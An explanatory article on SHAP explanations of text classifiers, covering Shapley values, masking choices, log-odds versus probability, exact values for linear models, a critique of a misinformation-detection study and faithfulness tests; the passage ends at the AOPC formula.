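# SHAP explanations of text classifiers: what they show about a model's reasoning and its confidence

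## How SHAP divides a prediction among words

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a method for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model by dividing that output among the features of the input. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), and a software library also called SHAP computes it. For a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes such as "positive" and "negative", the features are usually words or tokens (the words and word fragments into which software cuts a text). Each gets a SHAP value, or attribution, which is positive if the word raised the model's score for the class in question and negative if it lowered the score. The library colours words with positive values red and words with negative values blue.

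One of the library's own tutorials, SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers*, explains how a neural network classified the message "i didnt feel humiliated". The network chooses among six emotions. It gave sadness a probability of 99.6%, and these are the SHAP values for that class:

| Word | SHAP value for "sadness" |
|---|---|
| i | −0.197 |
| didnt | −0.092 |
| feel | 1.217 |
| humiliated | 6.540 |

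On screen, "humiliated" is bright red, and "i" and "didnt" have almost no colour. The definition of a SHAP value does not imply that the model predicted sadness because of the word "humiliated", or that a value as large as 6.54 means the model is confident, though a reader will probably conclude both.

The example already raises a small problem for the first conclusion. The writer denies feeling humiliated, yet "didnt" gets a value near zero. The sentence comes from the *emotion* dataset, a collection of Twitter-style messages, which labels it as sadness. The dataset also labels "i didnt really feel that embarrassed" as sadness and "i do not feel reassured anxiety is on each side" as joy, so a network could do well on such messages while ignoring negation altogether. The value near zero could mean that the network does ignore negation, or that "didnt" raises the score next to some words and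 lowers it next to others, with the effects cancelling out, and the coloured sentence would look the same in both cases.

### Log-odds and probability

The values in the table are in log-odds. If a classifier gives a class the probability p, the log-odds of that class are

L = ln( p / (1 − p) ), and in the other direction p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0. Positive log-odds mean that the class is more likely than not, and reversing the sign changes p to 1 − p. Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, computes the log-odds by summing a contribution from each word.

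| Log-odds | Probability | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.004 |

The last column matters for the second conclusion because it shows that one unit of log-odds changes the probability by 23 percentage points at the top of the table and by less than half a point at the bottom. Near 0 or 1, large changes in log-odds barely change the probability, an effect called saturation. A classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the class it predicts, therefore depends on the total log-odds, and each SHAP value is only part of that total. The library can also compute SHAP values directly in probability, which gives a different explanation of the same prediction.

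### The Shapley value

The rule for dividing the output comes from cooperative game theory, the part of mathematics that studies what groups of players can gain by working together. A game in this sense is a list. For every group S that the players could form, it gives the payoff v(S) that the group would earn without the others. Suppose all n players cooperate. How much of the total should each of them get? In *A value for n-person games* (1953), the mathematician Lloyd Shapley set out three axioms for an answer and proved that only one answer satisfies them. The share of player i is

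φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves player i out, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of players in S.

The second bracket is what player i adds by joining S. The first bracket is a weight: if the players enter a room one at a time in random order, it is the probability that player i finds exactly the group S already inside. So φᵢ is the average amount player i adds, taken over all possible orders of arrival. Merrick and Taly (2019) give the formula in both forms in *The Explanation Game*, and the random-order form is easier to work out by hand.

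Lundberg and Lee treat the features of one input as the players and the model's output as the payoff. With text, the tokens are the players. The user first has to pick one output to explain, because the emotion network produces six scores and "humiliated" has a separate SHAP value for each. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* applies the same idea to large language models, which are also classifiers if every possible next token counts as a class.

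### What it means for a word to be absent

The Shapley formula needs a value for every group of words, including, say, just "i" and "feel". A neural network has no natural way of running with words missing, so somebody has to decide what its output is for each group. The rule for this is called the value function, v(S), where S is the group of words present. Making a word absent is called masking, and it can mean deleting the word or replacing it with a placeholder or other text. The base value, φ₀, is the output when every word is absent. SHAP values divide the difference between the base value and the output for the full text among the words.

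(Game theorists normally give the empty group a payoff of zero. One can get the same effect by subtracting the base value from every v(S), as shapiq's *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, a tutorial for another library, does. The formula uses only differences, so the SHAP values stay as they were.)

Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output over all inputs that share the features in S, so their base value is the model's average output. For text, the SHAP library uses a cruder method, producing one masked text per group of words and taking no average. According to the SHAP documentation, its text masker by default replaces hidden tokens with the tokenizer's mask token, or with three dots if the tokenizer has none. The base value is therefore the model's output for a text with every word masked. For the emotion network's sadness output, it is −1.842, a probability of about 14%.

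A model's base value can also change from one text to another. On the *text plot* page of SHAP's documentation, the same film-review classifier has a base value of −0.72 for one review and −2.18 for the next, presumably because masking a longer text leaves more placeholders.

The choice of masking can substantially change how much words appear to contribute to a prediction. In SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, the classifier's log-odds of "positive" for "I like this movie." are 5.16. Replacing "like" and "this" with two mask placeholders lowers the log-odds to 0.60, but replacing both words with a single set of three dots lowers them only to 4.22. With the same classifier, adding "like this" to the rest of the sentence therefore raises the log-odds by either 4.56 or 0.94, depending on a setting in the explanation software.

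*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes SHAP as one of 26 explanation methods that work by removing features. It specifies each method by three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarise each feature's influence. The Shapley value is one way to summarise influence, and it doesn't determine the other two choices.

Merrick and Taly show how the treatment of absent features can change Shapley values, using a toy model that recommends every male applicant for a job with a moving company and does not use lifting ability. The applicant in their example is a man who lifts well. Under Lundberg and Lee's definition, which averages absent features over applicants who share the known ones, being male and lifting well each get 0.05. If we instead draw the absent features from the whole pool of applicants, being male gets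 0.10 and lifting well gets 0. Both methods give exact Shapley values. The results differ because every good lifter in the invented pool is male, so under the first definition, knowing that an applicant lifts well is enough to predict a recommendation.

### Four properties

Today's textbooks usually list four properties that single out the Shapley value. The most important here is efficiency, which says that the values account for the whole output:

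f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the model's output for the full text x. For "i didnt feel humiliated", the right-hand side is −1.842 − 0.197 − 0.092 + 1.217 + 6.540 = 5.626, which matches the network's output of 5.625 up to rounding.

Symmetry requires that two words get the same SHAP value if adding either one to any given group of other words changes the score by the same amount. The null-player property gives a value of zero to a word that doesn't change the score, whichever other words are present. Linearity requires that if one classifier's score is the sum of two other classifiers' scores, each word's SHAP value is the sum of its values for those two.

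Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different list of conditions. They call efficiency "local accuracy" and add "consistency", which means that if a model changes so that a word adds at least as much as before to every group of other words, the word's value must not go down.

These properties hold only relative to a value function. The toy hiring model doesn't use lifting ability, for example, yet lifting ability is not a null player in the game set up by Lundberg and Lee's definition. Efficiency holds for every model and every way of masking, however unreasonable. Checking that SHAP values sum correctly therefore tests the arithmetic, but not whether the masked texts were sensible inputs for the model.

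### A three-word text by hand

Suppose a classifier scores the film review "not very good". Its three words can form eight groups, including the empty group, and the classifier gives each group the following log-odds of "positive".

| Words present | Output v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.3 |
| not | −0.6 |
| very | 0.6 |
| good | 2.4 |
| not, very | −0.6 |
| not, good | −1.5 |
| very, good | 3.0 |
| not, very, good | −0.9 |

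The base value is 0.3 and the output for the full text is −0.9, so the three SHAP values must sum to −1.2. The words can become visible to the model in six different orders, but each word keeps its place in the sentence. In the first row below, "not" appears first and moves the output from 0.3 to −0.6, a contribution of −0.9. Then "very" appears and changes nothing, and "good" takes the output from −0.6 to −0.9.

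| Order of arrival | not | very | good | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −0.9 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| not, good, very | −0.9 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| very, not, good | −1.2 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| very, good, not | −3.9 | 0.3 | 2.4 | −1.2 |
| good, not, very | −3.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 | −1.2 |
| good, very, not | −3.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 | −1.2 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **−2.45** | **0.40** | **0.85** | **−1.2** |

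Every row sums to −1.2 because each order starts at the base value and ends at the model's output for the full text. The averages therefore also sum to −1.2, as the efficiency property requires.

The formula gives the same result. For three players, the weights are 1/3 when the group S is empty, 1/6 when it has one member and 1/3 when it has two. The SHAP value of "not" is therefore (−0.9)/3 + (−1.2)/6 + (−3.9)/6 + (−3.9)/3 = −2.45.

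The SHAP value of "good" is positive, so the software would colour it red. But adding "good" lowers the score whenever "not" is already present, as it is in this review. The positive value comes entirely from orders in which "good" is added before "not", that is, from the outputs for "good" and "very good", which are texts that the reviewer did not write. Log-odds of −0.9 mean a probability of 0.29 for "positive", so the classifier calls the review negative with a confidence of 0.71.

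### How software obtains the values

Each additional word doubles the number of groups. Three words need eight runs of the model and twenty need more than a million, which is why Basu (2025), in *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP*, calls exact calculation infeasible for most models. In practice, people estimate the values or compute closely related ones.

The obvious estimate is to draw some orders of arrival at random and average over those. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP gets similar accuracy from fewer runs of the model. It takes a sample of word subsets, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted linear regression with one coefficient per word. Lundberg and Lee prove that with one particular set of weights the coefficients are the Shapley values. A subset in which s of the n words are present gets the weight

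(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. In a ten-word text, a subset with a single word present has a weight of 0.1 and a subset with five words present has a weight of about 0.0014. The nearly empty and nearly complete texts count for most. The proof concerns the regression over all subsets, and a sample gives only an approximation, so the values vary somewhat from run to run. Mindful Modeler puts the cost for a language model at a couple of hundred calls or more.

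For text, the library usually uses a different procedure, the Partition explainer. It arranges the tokens in a tree of nested chunks, divides the credit between the largest chunks, and then repeatedly divides each chunk's credit among its parts. The results are Owen values, which are related to Shapley values but designed for players in groups. According to the SHAP documentation, an exact calculation with a balanced tree takes time quadratic in the number of features, whereas the ordinary calculation takes exponential time. This procedure produced the numbers for "i didnt feel humiliated".

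The software often runs the model fewer times than there are tokens in the text, and it then leaves some chunks undivided. In one film review on the *text plot* page, a passage of 82 tokens has a single value of 1.306, so readers can learn almost nothing about any one of those words from the red behind it.

Linear models need none of this. If f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where xᵢ might be the number of times that word i occurs in the text, and if one treats the features as independent, then the SHAP value is exactly

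φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

with E[xᵢ] standing for the average of xᵢ over a set of reference texts. The base value is the output for an average text, b + w₁E[x₁] + … + wₙE[xₙ]. (Lundberg and Lee print it as b alone, which must be a slip, since the values would then fail to sum to the output unless the average terms happened to cancel.) For logistic regression all of this is in log-odds. The formula also gives a value to words that do not occur in the text at all: with xᵢ = 0 it comes to −wᵢE[xᵢ]. The SHAP documentation remarks, about a linear classifier of film reviews, that such missing words are sometimes as important as the ones on the page.

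## Linear text classifiers, where SHAP can be checked exactly

A linear text classifier multiplies each word's count by a weight and adds up the results. The weights describe the model completely, so anyone can check a SHAP explanation against them. A neural network has no single weight for each word, so it is easiest to learn what SHAP values mean from linear models.

The SHAP formula for linear models, φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), takes only a few lines to derive from the score f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose we keep the actual values of the words in a group S and fill in all the others from randomly chosen reference texts, paying no attention to which words are in S. The average output is then

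v(S) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ (over words in S) + Σ wᵢE[xᵢ] (over all other words)

Adding word i to S changes its term from wᵢE[xᵢ] to wᵢxᵢ and leaves every other term the same. This change is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]) whichever words are already in S, so its average over all orders of adding the words is also wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]).

Lundberg and Lee state the formula for independent features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) points out that it also holds when the words in real text are dependent, as long as the procedure fills in the absent words as if they were independent of the ones present. The formula also covers linear probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal features as input. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) applies it to such probes.

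### Exact for log-odds, not for probability

In logistic regression, f(x) is the log-odds. The derivation breaks down for the probability, because the amount a word adds to a probability depends on what the other words have already done to it. Take a classifier of film reviews with two words, "superb" and "fun", each of which occurs in half of all reviews, independently of the other. Its log-odds of "positive" are −2, plus 4 if "superb" is present, plus 1 if "fun" is present. For a review that contains both words, the exact SHAP values on the two scales are:

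| | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.5 | 0.555 |
| superb | 2.0 | 0.352 |
| fun | 0.5 | 0.046 |
| Output | 3.0 | 0.953 |

"Superb" gets four times as much credit as "fun" in log-odds, matching the ratio of their weights, but nearly eight times as much in probability. "Fun" raises the probability by 5.5 percentage points if it is added first and 3.6 if it is added second, so the right-hand column requires averaging over orders. Converting the left-hand column to probabilities would not give the same values, because log-odds of 0.5 correspond to a probability of 0.622, while the average probability is 0.555.

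With two words the averaging is trivial, but with thousands it is a serious computational problem. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that, for independent features, computing a model's SHAP values is as hard as computing its average output. For a linear score, the average output is easy to find, since one just puts in the average word counts. For the probability given by logistic regression, they show that the task is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of counting problems for which nobody expects a fast general method. (The result is about exact values. One can still estimate them by sampling.)

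*FakeSpotter* (2026), which presents a misinformation detector, describes the SHAP library's linear explainer as computing exact Shapley values for logistic regression "without approximation". This claim and the hardness result are both correct, because *FakeSpotter* explains log-odds and the hardness result concerns probabilities.

### Credit for words that are not there

The formula's reference point is the average text, which leads to results that surprise people. Suppose another film-review classifier has an intercept b of −0.2 and nonzero weights for only three words. Its input is "The cast is great and so is the ending."

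| Word | Weight | Count here | Average count | Weight × count | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| bad | −2.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| the | 0.1 | 2 | 6.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| **Sum** | | | | **1.7** | **1.1** |

The log-odds of "positive" are −0.2 + 1.7 = 1.5, a probability of 0.82. The base value is 0.4, and adding the SHAP values to it also gives 1.5.

"Bad" gets 0.6 for not appearing. That is reasonable, given that the average review contains some "bad" and this one has none, but a display that colours only the words on the page would leave it out, along with more than half of the net movement away from the base value. SHAP's *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, the film-review tutorial that remarks on such missing words, has a real case: the entry "bad=0" in the explanation of an admiring review of *Twelve Monkeys*. (The tutorial also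 tells readers that higher SHAP values make a negative review more likely, and in the next sentence that red features make a positive one more likely. The second is correct.)

The word "the" has a positive weight and occurs twice, but its SHAP value is negative because the average review contains it six times. Each deletion would lower the log-odds by another 0.1, although a reader who saw the word in blue on screen might expect deleting it to raise the score.

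Lundberg and Lee's missingness condition requires that a feature missing from the input get a value of zero. This doesn't rule out credit for "bad" even when its count is zero, because a zero in a table of word counts is a known value. The feature would be missing only if we didn't know the count. In contrast, when SHAP explains a neural network by masking tokens, it assigns values only to the tokens in the text, so a word that doesn't occur can't receive one.

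A simpler way to divide up a linear score is to multiply each word's weight by its count, with zero as the baseline. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) does this to pick out the words that support or contradict a linear classifier's prediction, considering only words that occur in the document. Both methods describe the model correctly, but weight × count measures the difference from an empty text, while SHAP measures the difference from an average text.

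A correct SHAP explanation can look wrong when it is judged against weight × value. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, used weight × value as the true importance of each feature in logistic regression and tested how closely SHAP and two other methods matched it on 20 datasets. Agreement varied widely, and some rank correlations were small or even negative. Their toy example suggests one reason. It has two inputs, 1 and 0, each with a weight of 0.422, so their true scores by this standard are 0.422 and 0. If both inputs average 0.5, the exact SHAP values are 0.211 and −0.211, which would be scored as inaccurate even though they were calculated correctly. The two standards coincide if the features are shifted to have an average of zero, which fits with the paper's finding that preprocessing strongly affected the results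 for logistic regression. Some of the disagreement may also be estimation error.

### Words that occur together

So far the procedure has filled in absent words without considering the words present. Chen and colleagues call this the interventional approach, and they call Lundberg and Lee's definition, which does consider the words present, observational. Words are often correlated, and the two approaches can then give different results, as in the toy hiring model.

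Suppose "Hong" and "Kong" each occur in 10% of news articles, always together and once each. A classifier gives "Kong" a weight of 2 and "Hong" a weight of 0. In an article that contains both, the interventional values are 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8 for "Kong" and 0 for "Hong". With the observational approach, the presence of either word implies the other, so whichever is added first raises the expected score by 1.8 and the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each word gets 0.9.

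Chen and colleagues describe the interventional values as true to the model and the observational ones as true to the data. If you want to know what the classifier would do with an edited article, you need the former, since deleting "Hong" would have no effect. If you want to know which words carry information about the label, it makes little sense to ignore "Hong" just because the training procedure happened to put all the weight on its twin. (Another training run might split the weight differently, and the interventional values would change with it.)

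They illustrate the difference with three features, weights of 1, 2 and 3, and an input where every feature is 1 and the averages are 0. If the features are independent, the SHAP values are 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third features have a correlation of ρ, working the example through gives observational values of 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2 for those two, so both approach 2.5 as ρ approaches 1.

In their first real example, Chen and colleagues used a health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). BMI's interventional value is zero for everybody, whereas the observational method gives it credit because it correlates with the features the model uses. Observational values could therefore reveal that a lender's model depends indirectly, through other features, on a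 sensitive attribute the lender left out, although they note that a plain correlation analysis could too.

They then ran one experiment for each side. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default on a loan, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and set the features to their averages one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is unsurprising, as they more or less acknowledge, because setting a feature to its average removes exactly its interventional SHAP value from the log-odds. The experiment therefore illustrates the definition and is not much of a test.

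In the second, more informative experiment, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response by summing those 40 measurements and adding noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to exactly zero and tends to pick one feature from a correlated group. Ranking genes by average absolute SHAP value recovered more of the 40 with observational values than with interventional ones. But interventional values gave a similar benefit when they used an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the observational values had taken six hours to estimate.

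The observational approach also suits text poorly. Chen and colleagues make it workable by assuming that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. Word counts are far from normally distributed, because most of them are zero in any given text. According to SHAP's documentation, the linear explainer also supports only the interventional option for sparse data, the storage format that most word-count classifiers use. People who use the library to explain linear text classifiers will therefore usually get values that follow the weights.

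*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial, and *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) objects that the interventional approach evaluates the model on inputs unlike anything in its training data, such as an article with "Hong" but no "Kong". This objection is weaker for a linear model than for a neural network, because a linear model's score is still the sum of its weighted counts, so we know exactly how it behaves on strange texts.

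### A test on news articles

*Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text* (Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers, 2022) contains the most pointed criticism of SHAP for linear text classifiers. The paper uses NELA-GT-2019, a collection of 1.12 million articles from 260 news sources. Every article from a source that fact-checkers rate as unreliable is labelled unreliable, whatever its content, so a classifier can do well by recognising the publisher.

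To measure how much this happens, Bašić and colleagues drew two subsets of 16,000 articles, with equal numbers of reliable and unreliable ones. They split one subset randomly into training and test sets, and split the other so that no outlet appeared in both sets. They trained a logistic regression and DistilBERT, a small neural language model, on each subset.

| Model | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, unseen outlets | Drop in points |
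|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.75% | 74.48% | 9.27 |
| DistilBERT | 91.32% | 75.40% | 15.92 |

Both models evidently relied in part on features of particular outlets, and the neural network's large lead almost disappeared on unfamiliar outlets. Bašić and colleagues could therefore check whether SHAP would reveal this known flaw.

The logistic regression used the 30,000 most frequent words, word pairs and word triples. Its inputs were TF-IDF values, which measure how often a term occurs in a text and are scaled down for terms that occur in many texts. Function words such as "the" and "on", which people often remove, were deliberately kept. The features of the random-split model were ranked once by the size of their weights and once by their absolute SHAP values averaged over the whole dataset, and the top features in the two rankings were compared.

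The lists did not agree well. Their overlap peaked at 10 of the top 17 features (58.82%). It exceeded 50% only for some list lengths between 13 and 33, and it settled at 35 to 40% beyond 46 features. The two top-50 lists shared 18 features.

Of the outlet names that the model had learned, only "tass", the Russian news agency, was in SHAP's top 50. It ranked 3rd by weight but 30th by SHAP. The missing names included "ap" (the Associated Press), which ranked 7th by weight, "natural news" (9th), "cnsnews" (23rd), "breitbart" (30th), "msnbc" (41st), "cnn" (43rd) and "rt" (46th). Of the 32 features in SHAP's top 50 but not in the top 50 by weight, 20 were function words or combinations of them, such as "and", which ranked 462nd by weight, "is" (906th), "that" (1,125th) and "the" (6,557th).

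Bašić and colleagues concluded that SHAP misses the bias towards particular sources, highlights many irrelevant features, and might not be suitable for text.

### Why the two lists differ

Most of this does not follow, because the lists measure different things. From the linear formula, the average absolute SHAP value of a feature over a dataset is

average |φᵢ| = |wᵢ| × average |xᵢ − E[xᵢ]|

The second factor is the typical distance of the feature from its average. It is tiny for a word that hardly ever occurs and much larger for one whose use varies from text to text. If a word has the value a in a fraction p of texts and is absent from the rest, the distance is 2ap(1 − p), so it is roughly proportional to how common the word is. Compare an outlet's name with a function word, using invented numbers:

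| | Outlet name | Function word |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 8 | 0.5 |
| Use | value 0.5 in 1% of texts | varies in nearly all texts |
| Average distance from the mean | 0.0099 | 0.2 |
| Average absolute SHAP value | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The function word ranks higher, although its weight is a sixteenth of that of the outlet's name. In an article that contains the name, the name's SHAP value is 8 × (0.5 − 0.005) = 3.96, enough by itself to raise the article's probability from 50% to 98%. The function word typically contributes about 0.1 in either direction, so the name would stand out immediately in an explanation of that article. It disappears from the global list because that list averages over all articles, including the 99% where the name is absent and its SHAP value is −0.04.

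*FakeSpotter* ranks its features in the same way, and describes the average absolute value as combining the size of a feature's contributions with their frequency. This description is fair, and it means a common word with a small weight can outrank a rare word with a large one even when the SHAP values are correct.

A feature's weight also depends on its scale, so the weights aren't the "gold standard" of importance that Bašić and colleagues take them for. If you multiply all the values of a feature by ten and divide its weight by ten, the model's predictions and the feature's SHAP values stay the same, but the feature falls down the list of weights. With TF-IDF inputs, the size of a weight depends partly on how the formula scales that term. It is also wrong to call "the" irrelevant if its weight isn't zero. In almost every article, the model responds very slightly to how often the writer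 uses it.

It's unclear whether averaging explains the whole discrepancy. A word that ranks 6,557th by weight would need a much larger average distance from its mean than the words above it to rank as high as SHAP places it. The paper reports ranks and plots the sizes of the largest contributions, but it doesn't list the weights or the average distances. An easy check would be to multiply each weight by the feature's average distance from its mean and compare the resulting list with SHAP's. If the two lists matched, SHAP would have done what its definition requires. Bašić and colleagues don't report this check.

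The SHAP list also contained signs of the sources that would have given an attentive reader reason to be suspicious. The feature "apos", which ranks first among the shared features in both orders, is presumably left over from the code that web pages use for an apostrophe. "Read more", which is also in both lists, looks like the text of a link. Neither has anything to do with reliability, and both probably reflect how particular sites format their pages.

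The study's practical warning does hold in a narrower form. A list of average absolute SHAP values is not a reliable way to check whether a classifier has learned the names of publishers, because a name that decides the outcome in 1% of articles can rank low on it. Averaging only over the articles that contain the term would help. In the invented example, that gives 3.96 for the outlet's name and leaves the function word near 0.1 or 0.2.

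A comparison within a single text gives a very different impression of SHAP. Naylor, French and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, trained a logistic regression to predict from admission notes whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. For one note, they compared the words that truly contributed most to the model's prediction with SHAP's top words. The lists matched except that one had a placeholder for numbers where the other had "coumadin", a blood thinner. The list from LIME, a rival explanation method, shared only two words with the true list. The comparison is fair because the lists all describe the same note, but one note can't show how often SHAP does so well.

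### A word that pushes both ways

Bašić and colleagues also noticed that the same word was sometimes the top contributor towards "reliable" in one article and towards "unreliable" in another. They call this impossible and take it as a sign that SHAP is unreliable.

A word with a weight towards "unreliable" can have a SHAP value towards "reliable", because SHAP values change sign when the word's TF-IDF value crosses its average. Suppose the weight is 5 and the average value is 0.10. In an article where the word's value is 0.30, its SHAP value is 5 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 1.0, towards "unreliable". In an article where its value is 0.02, its SHAP value is 5 × (0.02 − 0.10) = −0.4, towards "reliable", and this may be the largest SHAP value in magnitude if the other words contribute little. Weight × value, by contrast, always has the same sign as the weight because TF-IDF values are never negative.

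### What the study leaves unstated

The paper does not specify which of the library's explainers produced the values for logistic regression, whether they were in log-odds or probability, or which reference texts were used to compute the averages. The global list contains word pairs, so the values were probably assigned to the TF-IDF features and not to the tokens of each article. If the explainer used sampling or explained probabilities, the simple formula would not reproduce its values exactly.

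The choice of reference texts could matter a lot for rare words. SHAP's masker for independent features uses at most 100 reference texts by default, and a random sample of 100 articles has a 37% chance of missing a word that occurs in 1% of articles. If the sample missed the outlet's name, the name's estimated average would be 0, and its average absolute SHAP value would be 0.04 instead of 0.08. If two of the sampled articles contained the name, that figure would be about 0.12, and the name would rank above the function word. The name's SHAP value in an article that contains it would barely change, at 4.00 in the first case and 3.92 in the second.

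### Function words and punctuation in DistilBERT

Bašić and colleagues also looked at several dozen explanations of DistilBERT's predictions. Running SHAP on the whole dataset would have taken too much computation, so there is no global list for this model. Function words were often among the 20 highest-ranked features of an article, and in one example 10 of the top 20 were punctuation marks. Punctuation seemed more prominent when the model's prediction was wrong, so they suggested that prominent punctuation might indicate uncertainty, but they did not test this.

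In an article about figure skating, "skating" was red in the headline, which meant it contributed to "unreliable", and blue in the first sentence. The skater's name, "Zagitova", was dark red in the headline and had no colour in the first sentence. A word-count model couldn't produce these differences, because it has one feature for all occurrences of a word. DistilBERT processes each occurrence separately and in context, so their SHAP values can differ, though Bašić and colleagues thought such large differences were unlikely in two passages so similar.

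Each of these observations comes from the explanation of a single article, so averaging over a dataset cannot account for any of them. DistilBERT has no list of word weights to check them against, and the highlighted commas could reflect either something the network uses or the way SHAP masks text.

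## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the model's output. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Readers will probably believe an explanation that highlights "humiliated" and distrust one that highlights a comma, but these are judgments of plausibility. A neural network has no list of word weights to check an explanation against, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, and the usual tests have problems.

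### Why a convincing explanation proves little

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflate the two ideas, and they cite Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper as an example. They worry most about a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is convincing but wrong.

They also argue that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Imagine a program that highlights random content words whenever a classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and they would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. (Likewise, even if prominent punctuation in DistilBERT's explanations does indicate uncertainty, that wouldn't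 show that DistilBERT relies on punctuation.)

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not ask people to rate explanations, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge an explanation wouldn't need one. The tests should not use correct labels either, since a faithful explanation of a mistaken prediction should show what led to the mistake. This rules out the common argument that SHAP is faithful because it highlights the words a sensible person would pick. People can judge explanations directly when they already know how the model works, as with linear classifiers and networks in which researchers have planted a shortcut.

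They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input where the explanation doesn't match what the model does. It is more useful to know how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of text than to know that it isn't perfectly faithful.

### Three claims about SHAP

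Calling SHAP faithful can mean that it correctly reports its own value function, that it predicts what happens when someone changes the words of a real text, or that it describes the model's internal computation. These claims need different evidence. The earlier review "not very good", with SHAP values of −2.45, 0.40 and 0.85 for "positive", can illustrate all three.

Testing the claim about the value function only requires checking the calculation, either by going through every group of words or, for a longer text, by drawing more samples until the values stop changing. Checking that the values sum to the right total isn't enough, because an explanation that gave −1.2 to "very" and nothing to the other two words would pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this sum check as one way of measuring faithfulness, but notes that methods with a guaranteed sum pass it trivially.

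A claim about the effect of edits is much stronger. Deleting "good" from this review raises the log-odds of "positive", as we saw, so its SHAP value of 0.85 is exactly correct but has the wrong sign if used to predict the effect of deleting the word. Evidence for a claim about edits has to come from edited texts, preferably ones somebody might write, since people who wonder what would have happened if the reviewer had left out "not" aren't imagining a placeholder in its place.

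SHAP can't by itself support a claim about a model's internal computation, because it uses only the model's outputs. The eight scores for "not very good" could come from a network that detects negation and reverses the score of the next adjective, or from a lookup table with eight rows, and the SHAP values would be identical. This example makes it hard to accept an assumption that, according to Jacovi and Goldberg, much of the literature makes, which is that two models reason in the same way if and only if they make the same predictions. Finding out how a model computes its output requires changing its internal parts and observing what happens.

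### Testing an explanation by removing words

Most tests remove the words that an explanation ranks highest and measure how the prediction changes. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the full text x, and let R be the set of top-ranked words. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) emphasises that the class stays fixed even if the model would predict another class after the removal. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction weakens without the top words. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means the top words alone nearly reproduce the prediction.

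The classifier labels "not very good" negative with a probability of 0.711. SHAP values for "negative" are those for "positive" with the signs reversed, so "not" ranks first with 2.45. Deleting "not" leaves "very good" and lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.047. Comprehensiveness is the size of that drop, 0.66. With "not" alone, the probability is 0.646, only 0.07 below the original, and this difference is the sufficiency score. Both scores are good, even though the SHAP value of "good" is a misleading guide to the effect of deleting that word.

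Researchers average over several sizes of R. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), for example, uses the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens, ranked by KernelSHAP and by LIME.

A deletion curve shows the probability as words disappear one after another, starting with the highest-ranked. An insertion curve shows it as they return to a masked text. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, condenses a deletion curve into one number:

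AOPC = [1 / (L + 1)] × Σ [ p(x) − p(x without the top k words) ], summed over k = 1, …, L

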